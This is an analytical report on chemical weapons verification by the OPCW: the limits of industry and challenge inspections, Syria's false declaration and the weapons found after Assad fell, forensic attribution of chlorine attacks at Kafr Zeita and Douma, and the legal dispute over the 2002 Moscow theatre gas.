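The OPCW's 2026 budget is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification. That is about €158,000 for each of 210 industry inspections, but the true cost is lower because the money also pays for other work, such as inspections of old and abandoned chemical weapons. The OPCW saves on travel by visiting more than one site on a trip, which it did 54 times in 2024. Even so, inspecting every eligible site once a year would take 25 times as many inspections as it made in 2024.

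### Do inspectors look in the wrong places?

One criticism of routine industry inspections is that they mainly confirm the compliance of law-abiding companies. A government that wanted to make nerve agent in secret would be unlikely to use a plant it had declared to the OPCW. It could build an undeclared one, which routine inspectors would have no right to visit. More than two-thirds of industry inspections go to makers of unlisted chemicals, nearly all of whom presumably have nothing to hide.

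Defenders of the system reply that a declared plant would otherwise be the easiest place to cheat. It already has reactors, trained chemists, waste treatment and a good reason to buy precursors in bulk. If inspections make such a plant too risky, a government that wants to cheat has to duplicate all of that in secret, buying equipment and chemicals through front companies and keeping more people quiet. Customs officers and foreign intelligence services then have more chances to notice. Inspections of innocent plants can therefore be useful even if they never catch anyone. The British guide describes their purpose similarly, as building confidence and deterring violations.

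How well inspections deter illegal production depends on the chance of a visit. If every site making unlisted chemicals had the same chance, a plant that began illegal production would face about a 3 per cent risk of inspection in the first year and 14 per cent over five years. It would also have five days' warning of a visit. A government with little to lose might accept that risk. At a Schedule 2 site, the risk is about 18 per cent a year, the warning is shorter and inspectors can stay four times as long, so inspection is a much more convincing deterrent there. Chlorine works receive no routine inspections, so this deterrent does not apply to them.

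The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) presents inspections and trade monitoring as measures that "ensure" scheduled chemicals serve only permitted purposes. "Ensure" is too strong, because Schedule 3 sites go an average of 37 years between visits. The inspection results do not establish whether the measures work either, since a year without a serious finding could mean that inspections deterred cheating, that nobody wanted to cheat, or that the cheating happened elsewhere.

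### Challenge inspections

The CWC's negotiators knew that routine inspections would miss undeclared sites, so they gave every member the right to demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The government there may not refuse. The treaty prescribes the procedure almost hour by hour:

1. The accusing state sends a request to the Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW. It must name the site and explain what violation it suspects and why.
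2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and only by a three-quarters majority of all its members. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.
3. The Director-General informs the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
4. The inspectors and their hosts negotiate the boundary of the area to inspect. While they do so, the inspectors may monitor the exits and check vehicles that leave. The hosts must let them inside within 108 hours of landing.
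5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours on the site, with managed access. They can analyse samples in a portable laboratory or send them to outside laboratories that have passed the OPCW's tests. In March 2026 there were 29 of these for environmental samples, in 24 countries, according to OPCW (2026).
6. The Council reviews the final report and considers whether the accused state broke the treaty. If it finds that the accuser abused the procedure, it may consider making that state pay some of the costs.

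The voting rule in the second step strongly favours inspection. The Council has 41 members, so a state that wants to block a request needs 31 votes within 12 hours. If the members cannot agree or do not vote, the inspection goes ahead. Under the BWC, by contrast, a single permanent member of the UN Security Council can stop an investigation.

The access rules are more favourable to the accused state. It gets 12 hours' notice and can negotiate for up to 108 hours, which gives it up to five days before inspectors gain access. A maker of unlisted chemicals gets the same five days' warning before a routine visit. The accused state could use that time to clean equipment and destroy documents. Removing large items would be riskier with inspectors watching the gates, and chemical residues can survive a hurried clean-up.

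### Why nobody has requested one

No member requested a challenge inspection between the treaty's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW repeated this at a UN conference that October. In March 2026 its Director-General described new accusations of chemical attacks in Sudan but did not mention a request for a challenge inspection.

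The OPCW's own explanation is that the threat has changed. Governments designed the challenge inspection in a different political climate, and their recent suspicions have mostly concerned the use of chemical weapons. They have instead asked the OPCW for other kinds of missions, including visits to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. These missions are easier to arrange when a government invites inspectors to its own territory.

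This can be only part of the explanation, because a visit to the victim's country serves a different purpose from a challenge inspection. After the Salisbury poisoning, OPCW experts tested samples in Britain and confirmed which chemical the attackers had used, but they could not look for the laboratory that made it. A challenge inspection in Russia might have allowed them to, but Britain did not request one.

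The accuser's own interests probably account for much of this reluctance. To name the right building, a government may have to reveal how it knows what goes on inside. If the information is wrong or out of date, or if the hosts use their five days to hide the evidence, the inspectors will find nothing and the accused state will present their report as proof of innocence. The accused state may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites. Because nobody has ever made a request, the first one would be a major diplomatic event, which gives each government a reason to leave it to another.

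Article IX also offers a milder option, in which a member asks the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another member, which has ten days to reply. Mauritania, Chad and Benin did this in June 2025 over allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, according to OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025). Sudan answered within the month, and the Council noted the answer and kept the matter on its agenda. Nine months later, the Director-General said in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that the organisation had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more and had no authority to act on its own initiative. A government that makes an accusation can therefore choose not to pursue it after receiving a denial.

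The right to request a challenge inspection, though unused, may still deter violations. A state planning a hidden weapons plant cannot count on keeping inspectors out, however secret the site, and refusing them entry would break the treaty and look like an admission of guilt. To keep the threat credible, the OPCW trains for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 13 of its inspectors practised in Slovakia with live chemical agents. Britain and other members have staged mock inspections on their own territory.

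The possibility of a challenge inspection deters a potential violator only if it believes that another member will request one. Each serious accusation that does not lead to a request makes this harder to believe. Syria concealed part of its chemical weapons programme for years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no member requested a challenge inspection.

The practical arrangements are incomplete too. The OPCW reported that, by the end of May 2025, 51 members had not told it where its inspectors should enter the country, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. Only 94 had provided either a standing clearance for unscheduled flights or a way to obtain clearance quickly. In the other 99, a team with a 12-hour timetable might have to wait for permission to land.

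## Syria's incomplete chemical weapons declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. American intelligence put the death toll at more than 1,000, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed under American and Russian pressure to give up its chemical weapons. It joined the CWC on 14 September, and the treaty took effect for Syria a month later.

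A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must tell the OPCW what chemical weapons it has, where it keeps them and where it made them. Syria therefore had to list its own secret arsenal during a civil war, and the inspectors had to start from that list.

### What Syria declared

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients for nerve agents. The CWC normally forbids members to send chemical weapons abroad, but because of the war, the UN Security Council and the OPCW's Executive Council let Syria ship the chemicals out. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time, recalls that the OPCW and the UN each wanted to lead the operation and settled on a joint mission. More than 30 countries and the European Union paid into the mission's fund.

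The last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, according to its monthly report for May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Assad no longer had the 1,300 tonnes that Syria had declared, but inspectors had verified the destruction against Syria's own list. If a government declares 100 bombs and hides another 50, inspectors can confirm that all 100 declared bombs were destroyed without finding the hidden ones. Inspectors therefore needed other evidence to establish whether Syria's list was complete.

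### How inspectors tested the list

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to look for that evidence. The team took samples at declared sites, interviewed people who had worked in the weapons programme and asked for records of purchases and production. It then compared the results with each other and with the declaration.

Part of this work was a material balance, like the audit of the ink maker's thiodiglycol. Suppose a weapons programme bought enough precursor for ten tonnes of agent but declared only seven. The other three tonnes might have gone into failed batches or weapons tests, or they might still be hidden. Inspectors can compare an ink maker's invoices with those of its suppliers and customers, but in Syria the government under suspicion controlled both the archive and the witnesses.

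The team recorded each gap it could not explain as an "outstanding issue". Three of them show how different these gaps could be.

One issue concerned a production facility that Syria had declared but said it had never used. Samples and other information indicated that nerve agents had been produced or loaded into weapons there. The OPCW asked Syria to declare the types and quantities involved. The evidence contradicted Syria's account, but residue cannot show how much agent was involved.

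In September 2020, inspectors took samples from large storage containers at a declared site. The samples contained an undiluted chemical warfare agent that Syria's account of the site did not explain. The inspectors knew which agent it was, but not how much of it the containers had once held or where the rest had gone.

The third was a gap in the count of chemical bombs. Syria said that it had converted about 2,000 of them into conventional bombs and then used or destroyed them. That could have been true, since an air force short of munitions might well refill old casings with explosive. But exploded bombs can't be counted, and without convincing records the team could not tell whether the missing bombs had been converted or hidden.

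The team eventually raised 26 issues, of which seven have been resolved. The proportion resolved is a poor measure of how much of the programme remains unexplained, because one issue may concern a few laboratory samples and another thousands of munitions. The OPCW describes the 19 open issues as involving potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

Syria also slowed the work. In 2021 the OPCW proposed a round of talks in Damascus for May. Syria did not answer until August, when it suggested October, and it then refused a visa to a team member who had visited the country many times, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). It also moved, without authorisation, gas cylinders that inspectors wanted to keep as evidence, and ignored a request for information about what remained of them.

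### The demand of July 2020

By 2020 the OPCW had another reason to think the declaration was false. Its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The declared stockpile had left the country almost three years earlier, so Syria must either have kept some sarin back or made more. Fadel Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the Executive Council also inferred from the attacks that Syria secretly possessed chemical weapons.

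On 9 July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

1. declare the facilities where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah;
2. declare all the chemical weapons it still had, among them any sarin, the ingredients for making it and "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention";
3. resolve every outstanding issue in its original declaration.

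The double negative in the second item refers to chlorine that Syria intended to use as a weapon. The requirement to declare this chlorine follows directly from the general-purpose criterion, but declaring it is quite different from declaring sarin, because Syria could lawfully keep any amount of chlorine for its waterworks.

Even a government that wanted to comply might not have known what figure to declare. If the air force took cylinders from the civilian supply whenever it planned an attack, there may have been no separate weapons stock on the day the declaration was due, and zero might have been accurate. Declaring any higher figure would have meant admitting that some cylinders were intended as weapons, and Assad's government denied using chemical weapons at all.

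The OPCW would have had just as much trouble checking the answer. Chlorine is not on any of the Schedules, so the OPCW had no yearly declarations of Syrian production and imports to compare the answer with. Even if inspectors had built a national balance from scratch, records accurate to within 1 per cent would have left a margin of error of 100 tonnes if Syria used, say, 10,000 tonnes of chlorine a year. An attack needs far less than that. At Kafr Zeita in 2016, for example, investigators concluded that a helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

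A cylinder with fins welded to it, an order to an air base or a pilot's log is more likely than the chlorine itself to show a weapons purpose. The OPCW has since asked Syria for logs, daily reports and flight records from military sites. The 2020 demand was unlikely to produce information from a government that was hiding its weapons, but it did put on record that chlorine held for attacks is a chemical weapon that a state must declare, even though chlorine is not on any list.

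Syria completed none of the three measures in the 90 days. In April 2021 the conference of CWC members suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. This was the first such penalty against any member, but it was mild. Syria remained in the treaty with all its obligations, and its diplomats could still attend meetings and submit documents. Assad's government had not completed any of the measures by the time he lost power.

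### New access after Assad

Rebel forces overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. A change of government does not cancel a state's treaty obligations, so the new authorities inherited the duty to correct the false declaration. They met the OPCW's Director-General in Damascus two months later, and inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025.

Syria declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved. By late May 2026, OPCW teams had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples. At that pace, 100 visits would take almost six years.

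The delays have come mainly from dangerous sites, a lack of resources and regional insecurity rather than Syrian reluctance. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), inspectors expected to find abandoned sites with leaking containers and unmapped minefields, and Syria had neither the equipment nor the money to destroy what they found. Air strikes by a neighbouring country postponed a mission in July 2025. In March 2026, OPCW staff left Syria because of threats in the region and resumed missions only after security improved.

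The early visits found chemical traces but no weapons. Samples from April 2025 contained indicators of nerve agents. In August 2025 inspectors sampled corroded, buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Samples taken from the same barrels in January 2026 contained a second agent. Former weapons experts also told interviewers about parts of the programme that Assad's government had not declared.

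Evidence can still disappear easily. One visit revealed that 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a location near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Pressurised cylinders are ordinary industrial equipment, so they may be much easier to hide or sell than a chemical bomb.

### The weapons found in 2026

In May 2026 a team visited several undeclared locations in Syria's northern coastal region and centre. It found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta in 2013, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

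On 15 June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, the empty munitions and two storage sites, at al-Qutayfah and Homs. In August, OPCW inspectors checked that the stocks matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in September that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)).

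Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that the bombs were in the CWC's Category 3, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemicals. The treaty defines munitions by their design, so Syria had to declare the bombs even though they were empty, and nobody had to establish what Assad's officers had planned to do with them.

Destruction has continued slowly. On 23 November Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, told the annual conference of CWC members that his country had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to the state news agency (Shatta 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

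### Restoring Syria's rights before the work was finished

The 2021 decision required Syria to complete all three measures from July 2020 before the suspension could be lifted. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none of them. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights anyway. Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision, and the Council adopted it by consensus, according to the German broadcaster DW.

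In November 2025, the members' conference had authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights in view of "any progress made" and declared that this would set no precedent. The case for restoring them is strong. The condition was meant to pressure a government that obstructed inspectors, and the new government was taking them to the sites. Insisting on every measure could have punished the new authorities for years because they could not find records that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed.

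The drawback is that the OPCW has now relaxed the only penalty of this kind it has ever imposed while 19 of the 26 issues remain open. A future violator could ask for the same treatment in return for partial cooperation, despite what the conference said about precedent. But Syria must still declare and destroy its weapons, and on the same day the Council approved inspection arrangements for both storage sites and a plan for verifying the destruction of the empty munitions.

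### Why the inspectors were right but found nothing

Assad's government never persuaded the OPCW that its declaration was complete, but it kept its bombs, rockets and at least one production facility away from inspectors for more than 11 years. The OPCW Director-General's statement in October 2025 that the former authorities had "continuously, but unsuccessfully" tried to mislead his staff is therefore only partly true.

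The methods that exposed Syria's false declaration were poorly suited to finding what it omitted. Residue in a declared plant is evidence of undeclared production, and a gap in the accounts may show roughly how much is unaccounted for, but neither shows where to look. Even knowing the location might not have been enough. The Executive Council's decision of September 2013 obliged Syria to let inspectors into any site, declared or not, without a challenge inspection, but they still depended on Assad's government for visas and safe passage, and it obstructed their work. After December 2024, the new government opened the sites, former insiders were willing to talk and, as Abdulghany notes, inspectors had documents that had been unavailable for more than a decade.

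The representative of Russia, Assad's main ally, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the OPCW's staff had politicised the Syrian file and dragged it out, and could have closed it much earlier. Some gaps in Syria's declaration probably did have innocent causes, since a country at war loses records and people, but clerical errors do not explain the omission of a production facility and two types of chemical munition. If the OPCW had accepted Syria's explanations, it would have certified the declaration as complete even though it left out the type of rocket used at Ghouta.

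The OPCW's refusal to close the file also helped when Assad fell, because the organisation already had a legal mandate, 19 specific questions and a long list of places to look. Without them, the new government would have had to search a large and dangerous country with much less idea of what was missing.

The finds have confirmed that Assad's government hid weapons, but the number is still unknown. Even if all 42 bombs came from the 2,000 that Syria said it had converted, they would account for only about 2 per cent of that total. France warned the Security Council that the discoveries were only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. But much of the missing material may no longer exist, because the air force used it, somebody dumped it or it decayed in the ground like the contents of the buried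 barrels.

Syria's archives now offer the best chance of resolving the gaps in its declaration. Syria gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and more than 7,500 additional pages in March. By October the total had reached about 100,000 documents, according to the state news agency (Jeles 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). Purchase orders and production logs could let inspectors draw up the material balance that Assad's officials never allowed them to complete. The OPCW still reports on Syria every month, and the Sussex Harvard Information Bank lists the 157th report, dated 26 October 2026.

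## Finding who used chemical weapons in Syria

Inspectors who find chlorine in a warehouse have to work out what its owner intends to do with it, but the purpose is obvious once a helicopter has dropped a cylinder of it on a town. Assad's government claimed that its enemies had staged such attacks, and never that the chlorine was meant for water treatment. Investigators therefore had to establish whether an attack had happened, which chemical it involved and who was responsible.

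### Who was allowed to name the attacker

The OPCW set up its Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria, but the mission had no authority to name the attacker. In 2015 it examined 17 reported incidents in Idlib province, in which six people had died. Working mainly from interviews, the mission concluded that the incidents had probably involved a toxic chemical containing chlorine but could not firmly identify it, according to Arms Control Law's *Investigation of alleged chlorine attacks in the Idlib Governorate (Syria)* (2015).

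In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a second body to assign blame. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2016) described its task as identifying those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible" wherever the Fact-Finding Mission had found chemical weapons use. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for using mustard gas. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate, which ended in November 2017.

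For the next year and a half, neither the OPCW nor the Security Council had investigators who could name a perpetrator. The attacks on Saraqib and Douma happened during this period. On 27 June 2018, a special conference of CWC members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify perpetrators, exceeding the required two-thirds majority. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019.

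The team may investigate an attack only if the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and the joint mechanism has not reported on it. The Ghouta attack falls outside this mandate because UN inspectors investigated it in 2013, before the Fact-Finding Mission existed.

### The five reports

| Published | Place | Date of attack | Chemical | Party identified | Casualties |
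|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin on the 24th and 30th, chlorine on the 25th | Syrian air force | At least 106 people affected |
| April 2021 | Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 12 named people affected |
| January 2023 | Douma | 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 43 killed, dozens more affected |
| February 2024 | Marea | 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | 11 named people injured |
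| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 35 injured, dozens more affected, no deaths |

In all four chlorine attacks, the team concluded that the helicopters were working for the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian army unit.

### From a cylinder to an air base

In autumn 2016, opposition forces were advancing towards the city of Hama. Some used caves in a valley near Kafr Zeita as bases, and a hospital occupied another cave about 300 metres away. On the evening of 1 October, lookouts warned of an approaching helicopter. People heard something hit the ground without the loud explosion of an ordinary barrel bomb, then noticed a smell like chlorine cleaning products. The OPCW (2026) identified 62 people with symptoms, 35 of whom received hospital treatment.

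The team opened its investigation in March 2024 and could examine the cylinder, which the OPCW had held since April 2017. According to markings on its head, the cylinder was an industrial vessel made in 2001 to hold up to 160 kg of chlorine, a thousandth of the amount released at Ypres. In a correction, the OPCW (2026) noted that such cylinders have many uses and that the markings do not show where this one came from or what it contained.

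Someone had turned the cylinder into a bomb, making changes that a water company would have no reason to make. A tail fin and steel straps lay near the point of impact, and a curved dent in the cylinder's head suggested that it had carried a steel nose cap. These parts would have made the cylinder fall nose first and made it more likely to burst. The undamaged screw threads showed that the cap that normally protects the valve was not in place on impact.

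Chemical analysis showed that the cylinder had held chlorine. Chlorine leaves chloride behind when it reacts with metal, and laboratories found seven times as much chloride in rust from the cylinder's neck as in rust from its body. A compound that forms when chlorine reacts with paint was 21 times as concentrated near the neck. Both results suggest that the gas escaped from the top.

The broken brass valve was more specific evidence. It had turned red-brown because something had stripped the zinc from its surface and left copper. In laboratory tests, chlorine gas turned brass the same colour within 30 minutes, while bleach turned it black-green and hydrochloric acid only slightly brown.

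One expert calculated from the damage that the cylinder had hit the ground at 120 metres per second, or about 430 km/h. Another ran more than 40,000 simulations to find what kind of drop could produce that impact. The cylinder could have fallen from a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast one above 550 metres, or an aeroplane below 150 metres. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and no nearby building or hillside was high enough to have dropped the cylinder from.

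The opposition had no crewed aircraft. The team listed 13 airfields within range of an Mi-8/17, the type of transport helicopter it thought was most likely used. It excluded six that opposition forces held, one too close to the front line, and two where satellite images showed no Mi-8/17s. Witnesses, including five lookouts, consistently named one of the remaining four, Hama, which is 34 km from Kafr Zeita.

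### Could somebody have staged the attack?

Assad's government had argued that a chemical attack on an open valley would be militarily pointless, so the team tested two ways someone might have staged one.

The team judged it highly unlikely that a hoaxer had planted an empty commercial cylinder in the valley. The hoaxer would have had to reproduce the damage of a high-speed impact without leaving traces of explosive, then apply several chemicals in the right proportions from the cylinder's neck to its body.

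The colour of the valve is evidence against the easier alternative, that someone moved the cylinder from an earlier, genuine attack. The red-brown surface soon disappears under further corrosion. At Saraqib, a similar valve was red-brown within 12 hours of the attack and visibly corroded two weeks later. The Kafr Zeita valve was still red-brown about 15 hours after the reported attack. The team also knew of no other recent cylinder attack nearby.

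The team also argued that a hoaxer would have had to predict the bomb's design, because this was the first known chlorine bomb with an arrangement of straps and fins that the Syrian military later used repeatedly. This argument would not persuade somebody who thinks the same people also staged the later attacks, but the evidence from the impact damage and the chemistry does not depend on it.

The evidence about the helicopter is weaker than the evidence about the chlorine. In September 2025 Syria's new authorities gave the team flight records from Hama, but these contain no matching flight. Experts told the team that the air force might have left a chemical mission out of its records. That is plausible, but it makes the records weak evidence for or against such a flight. The team also could not authenticate a recording said to be of the pilot.

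Russia also flew Mi-8/17s in the area and shared control of the airspace with Syria. The team found no information that anyone but the Syrian air force had flown this helicopter, and it relied partly on the attack's similarity to later Syrian attacks. Some testimony is imprecise. At least 14 witnesses described a yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but the sun set at 18:16 and the team placed the attack between 19:00 and 19:40.

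The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which UN commissions of inquiry also use. It requires a sufficient and reliable body of information, but less certainty than a criminal conviction does. The Kafr Zeita evidence meets this standard for attributing the attack to the air force because the cylinder, the witnesses and the simulations support each other. It does not identify the person who ordered the attack. The team learned that the military's General Command had delegated authority to use chlorine to field commanders, but it could not establish the chain of command for this attack.

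### Why chlorine is the hardest case

Before a chlorine attack, there may be no separate weapons stock to find. An inspector who visited the day before might have seen only some scrap metal and industrial supplies of chlorine, which is lawful and unlisted.

After an attack, chlorine gas disperses and reacts, leaving mostly chloride, which is also in table salt. Chlorine causes coughing, wheezing and sore eyes, but so do other irritants. Sarin is easier to trace than chlorine, which varies little between suppliers. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism used impurities to link the sarin at Khan Shaykhun to a precursor from Syria's stockpile.

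At Kafr Zeita, establishing who dropped the chlorine took more than nine years, new laboratory research and a cylinder that had survived the war.

### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive, a chlorine cylinder hit the roof of an apartment building in Douma, near Damascus, and released gas that killed 43 people. A second cylinder went through the roof of another building and landed on a bed. A week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached either building, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government targets in response. The inspectors' findings would bear on whether the air strikes were justified as well as whether Syria was responsible. Russia later accused the OPCW team of trying to justify the strikes, according to EA WorldView.

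The Fact-Finding Mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. It called the cylinders a "possible" source of the chemical.

Two OPCW inspectors disputed this. Ian Henderson, an engineer, concluded in an assessment leaked in May 2019 that somebody had probably placed both cylinders by hand. A second inspector, who had worked on early drafts of the mission's findings, accused managers of removing important doubts. He said that samples contained only traces of chlorinated compounds and that toxicologists had thought the victims' rapid foaming at the mouth was inconsistent with chlorine poisoning.

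The OPCW hired outside investigators to look into the leak. In February 2020 they concluded that both men had breached confidentiality. The Director-General said that Henderson had not belonged to the mission, which Henderson disputes, and that the second inspector had left before most of the analysis. The inquiry was about the leak, so it did not settle whether the dissenters' technical objections were right.

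In its attribution report, the OPCW (2023) answered Henderson's objections in detail. He had calculated that a cylinder dropped from 500 metres or more would have gone straight through the first building's roof. Since the cylinder had not, he inferred that someone had placed it there. The team's experts replied that he had given no reason for excluding a lower drop. This reply is strong because his calculation is evidence only against a high drop.

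Henderson had also argued that the second cylinder, with its valve intact, could not have fitted through the hole above the bedroom. The team estimated that the cylinder and its metal frame were originally 167.5 cm long and the hole was 166 cm. But the impact had bent the fins, which shortened the assembly to about 150 cm. The team's explanation of how the cylinder reached the bed is less certain. It thought the cylinder might have bounced off the floor and turned over, but its experts could see no dent in the floor, which debris partly covered.

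Placing the cylinders by hand would have been difficult. Each weighed almost 300 kg with its frame, and somebody would have had to carry them up several flights of stairs in two buildings, under shelling and without anyone noticing. According to flight observations, at least five Mi-8/17 helicopters were over Douma during the half-hour when witnesses said the attack happened.

To reassess the deaths, the team consulted a toxicologist who had not worked on the case and used two independent models of how the gas spread. The team concluded that the first cylinder had quickly filled the building with very high concentrations of chlorine, which would help explain why people collapsed so fast.

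Overall, the evidence favours the OPCW's account, although the critics could reasonably complain that a detailed public answer took more than three and a half years. Assad's government barred the team from the site and in July 2021 reported that both cylinders had been destroyed, so nobody can now run the tests on them that were so useful at Kafr Zeita.

### Russia's legal objection

Russia rejects both the Investigation and Identification Team and its findings. It argues that the CWC gives the OPCW no power to assign blame, that this power belongs to the Security Council, and that members cannot change this by an ordinary vote. In 2022 it told the OPCW that the 2018 decision was *ultra vires*, or beyond the organisation's legal powers, and that the treaty's duty to cooperate did not cover the team's work.

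The majority relies on Article VIII, which requires the conference of members to oversee the treaty, promote its purpose and review compliance. The treaty's rules for investigating alleged use also require inspectors to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapons. The team's mandate uses similar language and limits the team to establishing facts. The team cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state broke the treaty.

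The majority has the better argument, because members can hardly review compliance with a ban on use if they may not ask who used the weapon. Russia's objection has some force, since the negotiators could have explicitly created a body to attribute attacks and did not. Russia's reading would return attribution to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

### What happened to those identified

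The findings on Ltamenah led the OPCW to suspend Syria's voting rights. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed Security Council sanctions that Western governments had proposed after the joint mechanism's first findings against Syria.

The Douma investigation identified four alleged perpetrators from one air force unit, but the OPCW did not publish their names, according to Euronews (2023). The public report does name Brigadier-General Souheil al-Hasan as the commander of the helicopters. In the Kafr Zeita report, the OPCW blacked out the names of the Tiger Forces' commander and Assad.

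The team shares its evidence with a UN body that prepares case files for prosecutors but cannot try anyone itself. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in 2023 over the Ghouta attack. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was a serving head of state when it was issued, and judges then issued a new one. Assad has lived in Russia since his overthrow.

Deeb (2026) reports in *Syria chemical weapons partnership could strengthen accountability, center says* that Syria's new government now takes part in an international partnership against impunity for chemical attacks. As of July 2025, however, Syria had not passed the criminal legislation that the CWC requires. Abdulghany (2026) argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that prosecutors should charge detainees with chemical weapons offences only if they can identify a specific incident and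 evidence. The Kafr Zeita investigation gives them a well-documented incident, but they would still need to prove what an individual defendant did.

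## Disputes over what counts as a permitted purpose

In 2002, Russia admitted using a toxic chemical on a theatre full of people and said that the CWC did not forbid it. Assad's government, by contrast, denied carrying out chlorine attacks and never defended them as lawful. The dispute over Russia's claim was about law enforcement, which the treaty permits but does not define. Law enforcement is the only purpose on the treaty's closed list that lets a government use a chemical's toxic effects to subdue people.

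### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002, about 40 militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya, where it was fighting separatists. Three days later, Russian special forces pumped an aerosol, a mist of fine particles or droplets, into the building to knock everyone out, then stormed it and killed the militants. The aerosol caused nearly all of the hostage deaths, which a US State Department statement quoted by the news site LatestLY puts at 129.

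Russia's health minister said the gas was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid used in surgery, but did not name the exact compound. A decade later, chemists at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, published tests on clothing from two British survivors and urine from a third survivor. They found carfentanil, which vets use to sedate very large animals, and remifentanil, a short-acting surgical painkiller.

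Opioids slow breathing, and a large enough dose stops it. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose to the patient and keeps the airway open, but nobody could do that for hundreds of people in a dark hall. The OPCW's scientific advisers later said that aerosols of such drugs have a very low safety margin because the mist spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and the drug has to work fast. The special forces needed to knock out gunmen who had explosives before they could react, and a dose that does this in the far corner of a theatre may kill somebody sitting near a vent.

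Whether the gas was lawful depended on two points that the CWC leaves unclear. The first was whether the operation counted as law enforcement. Freeing hostages in the capital resembles police work, but the militants belonged to one side in a war, and the treaty forbids the use of toxic chemicals as a method of warfare. The second was which chemicals police may use, since the treaty doesn't specify them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that the decision to use the gas had not violated the hostages' right to life, but that the poor planning of the rescue had. Because the court was applying human rights law, its ruling did not settle whether the gas was lawful under the CWC.

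### Two readings of the exemption

The lawyers Abram Chayes and R. Justin Smith and the biologist Matthew Meselson had proposed answers to both questions in June 1994, before the treaty took effect. Their guidelines appear in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996), a record of hearings on whether the United States should ratify the treaty.

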